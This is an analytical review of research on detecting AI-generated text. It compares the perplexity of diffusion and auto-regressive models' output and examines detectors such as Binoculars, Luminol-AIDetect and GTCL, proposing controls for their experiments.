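Two auto-regressive models, IDEFICS and Phi-3-mini, also produced rephrased text with human-like perplexity, a pattern that Tarım and Onan attribute to diffusion. IDEFICS copied most of the original wording, which could explain its result. Phi-3-mini copied much less, but its rephrasings were still about as unpredictable as the human abstracts. By the same estimate as before, a perplexity detector would have an AUROC of 0.52 on Phi-3-mini's rephrasings and 0.55 on IDEFICS's, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 on the abstracts they generated from titles.

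Abstracts written from a title were predictable in both experiments. The results conflict on whether auto-regressive rephrasings are too, since LLaMA's had a perplexity of 18.4 and Phi-3-mini's 46.5. The prompts may partly explain the difference. Tarım and Onan put "Rephrase:" before the abstract, while Antipova and Horban asked for a rephrased academic abstract and nothing else. LLaMA's rephrasings overlapped very little with the source, which suggests that it may not have followed the shorter prompt as intended.

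### Separating copying from the method of generation

The most informative control would run LLaDA twice with the same prompts, temperature and number of steps, changing only the block size. With blocks of one token, LLaDA generates text strictly from left to right; with a single block of 128 tokens, it can fill the positions in any order. The comparison would therefore vary the order of generation while keeping the model and its training the same. If the rephrasings had a perplexity near 45 in both runs, the order of generation could not be the cause.

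A separate test could measure how much copying contributes to the perplexity by giving the scorer the original abstract before the rephrased one. Copied phrases would then be easy to predict, so the perplexity should fall sharply if copying accounts for most of it. Researchers could also compare LLaDA's rephrasings with auto-regressive ones that overlap about as much with their sources.

The number of steps needs to vary too. For text produced with LLaDA's sampling procedure, *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) reports an average negative log-probability per token of 4.30 with 8 steps, 2.92 with 64 and 2.72 with 256. Tarım and Onan used as many steps as tokens. Using fewer would save time but probably make the text less predictable, even when it is generated from a title.

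The comparison also needs to control for length. The models wrote at most 128 tokens, while human abstracts in the RAID benchmark average about 180 words. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity, so the limit made the machine texts look more human unless the human abstracts were equally short.

### Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on diffusion text

No published study appears to have run Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT on text from a diffusion language model. The perplexities above aren't enough to predict how either detector would perform, because both compare a text's log-perplexity with an expected value, and a diffusion model's settings could affect the log-perplexity and the expected value differently.

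In the example with "New York" and "Los Angeles", the scorer gives "York" a probability of 0.999 after "New", so the expected surprise at that position is only 0.008 nats. If the diffusion model fills both words at once and produces "New Angeles", the actual surprise there is 6.9 nats. Averaged over the four possible pairs, the log-perplexity is 2.07 nats per token and the entropy is 0.35. When the model fills the words one after another, both are 0.35.

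Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both treat a log-perplexity far above the expected value as a sign of human writing, so mismatched words from fast parallel decoding should make a text harder to detect. Text that a model generates one high-confidence token at a time should be easier to detect, like greedy text from an auto-regressive model. These are predictions from the formulas, and a modest experiment could test them.

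### Identifying a model from its decoding steps

A diffusion model's order of writing can reveal which model wrote a text, but only to someone who can watch it write. *Every Step Counts*, from October 2025, describes a method that records how each new token affects the model's confidence in the tokens it has already placed:

1. After each step, the method notes whether the confidence in each earlier token rose or fell.
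2. It gives each new token a value that depends on whether the earlier confidences all rose, all fell or moved in both directions.
3. It enters these values in a grid with one row per step and one column per position in the text.
4. For each candidate model, it fits a normal distribution to every cell, using grids from known responses.
5. It attributes a new response to the model under which the response's grid is most probable.

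The researchers tested the method on LLaDA and Dream, another diffusion model, after training both further on the same data. They also tried to tell apart two separately trained copies of the same model, and versions saved at different points in one training run. For answers of 32 tokens, the AUROCs were:

| What the method had to tell apart | Maths, perplexity | Maths, decoding steps | Code, perplexity | Code, decoding steps |
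|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA and Dream | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Two copies trained separately | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Two points in one training run | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

The decoding steps clearly contain information that perplexity doesn't measure. However, two runs can produce the same text by placing its words in a different order, so a reader can't recover the steps from the finished text. A version of the method that doesn't use the confidence values worked less well, and it still requires knowing which tokens the model had placed by the end of each step.

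A company that runs the model could record its diffusion steps, but the experiments compared models only with each other. A person's essay has no diffusion steps, so the method can't be used directly to determine whether a person or a machine wrote a text.

### Luminol-AIDetect: shuffling the sentences

Some detectors look for traces of left-to-right writing in the finished text. One is Luminol-AIDetect, the sentence-shuffling detector from La Cava and Tagarelli, who expect shuffling to disrupt machine text more than human text. It works as follows:

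1. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph but leaves the paragraphs in order. If a paragraph has only one sentence, it shuffles the words instead.
2. GPT-Neo computes the perplexity of the original and of the shuffled text.
3. The detector combines the two perplexities in several ways, including their sum, difference and ratio.
4. It checks whether each of these values is more typical of known human texts or known machine texts of the same kind, and takes a majority vote.

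On RAID, the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts, averaged over eight kinds of text. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 1.7%. La Cava and Tagarelli tuned their detector's settings separately for the two error rates, so a single version may not achieve both of its figures.

The rule for one-sentence paragraphs offers another explanation for these results. In RAID, every human text is one paragraph, whereas many machine texts have several, often with only one sentence each. The detector then shuffles whole sentences in the human text and single words in much of the machine text, which does far more damage. The ratio of shuffled to original perplexity follows this difference closely:

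| Kind of text | Paragraphs per machine text | Median ratio, machine | Median ratio, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 18.6 | 14.2 | 1.09 |
| Recipes | 15.2 | 4.3 | 1.34 |
| News | 9.7 | 11.0 | 1.27 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 6.3 | 1.44 | 1.23 |
| Books | 4.2 | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| Reviews | 3.6 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Reddit posts | 3.6 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Abstracts | 2.4 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

The large effects all occur where machine texts have many paragraphs. For abstracts, where paragraphs matter least, shuffling affects human and machine text about equally. The detector still finds 85% of the machine abstracts, probably because it also uses the original perplexity, which averages 4.8 for machine abstracts and 11.7 for human ones. In the other four kinds of text with median ratios below 2, shuffling affects machine text slightly more than human text, but one-sentence paragraphs could contribute there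 too. Removing all paragraph breaks before shuffling would show how much of the signal remains.

La Cava and Tagarelli describe the signal as an intrinsic property of auto-regressive generation, but all 11 generators in RAID are auto-regressive, and so is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the machine texts in their multilingual test. Without text from a diffusion model, their experiments can't show that the signal comes from auto-regressive generation.

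### Following a text through embedding space

Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Trajectory Discrimination for AI-Generated Text Detection*, also attribute their signal to left-to-right generation, but they don't use perplexity. Their detector, GTCL, cuts a text into overlapping windows of 64 words, each starting eight words after the one before. A language model turns every window into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning. If $z_i$ is the vector for window $i$, the detector learns from the steps between neighbouring windows:

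$$\delta_i = z_{i+1} - z_i$$

The idea is that text from a model that predicts each token from the previous ones should move through its subject in more regular steps than human text does. This was true on average in all three collections tested. Among peer reviews of scientific papers, for example, the variation in step size averaged 0.043 for machine text and 0.054 for human text. The total path was shorter for machine text in two collections but slightly longer in the third, a sample from RAID.

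GTCL is a trained detector. It learns from labelled human and machine texts to place texts of the same origin close together, and then classifies a new text by its nine nearest neighbours. Its accuracy, compared with Binoculars and DeTeCtive, another trained detector, was:

| Collection | GTCL | DeTeCtive | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| *New York Times* articles | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
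| RAID | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Binoculars was not trained on these collections, so DeTeCtive is the fairer comparison. GTCL also processes at most 32 windows, which cover only the first 312 words of texts that average between 975 and 2,072 words.

The machine texts came from 12 models, all auto-regressive, including ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Regular steps could come from left-to-right writing, chat training, or a habit of covering every subject in the same orderly way. Bonifazi and colleagues leave diffusion models to future work and expect GTCL would need changes to handle them, because its similarity measure assumes that a text develops in one direction.
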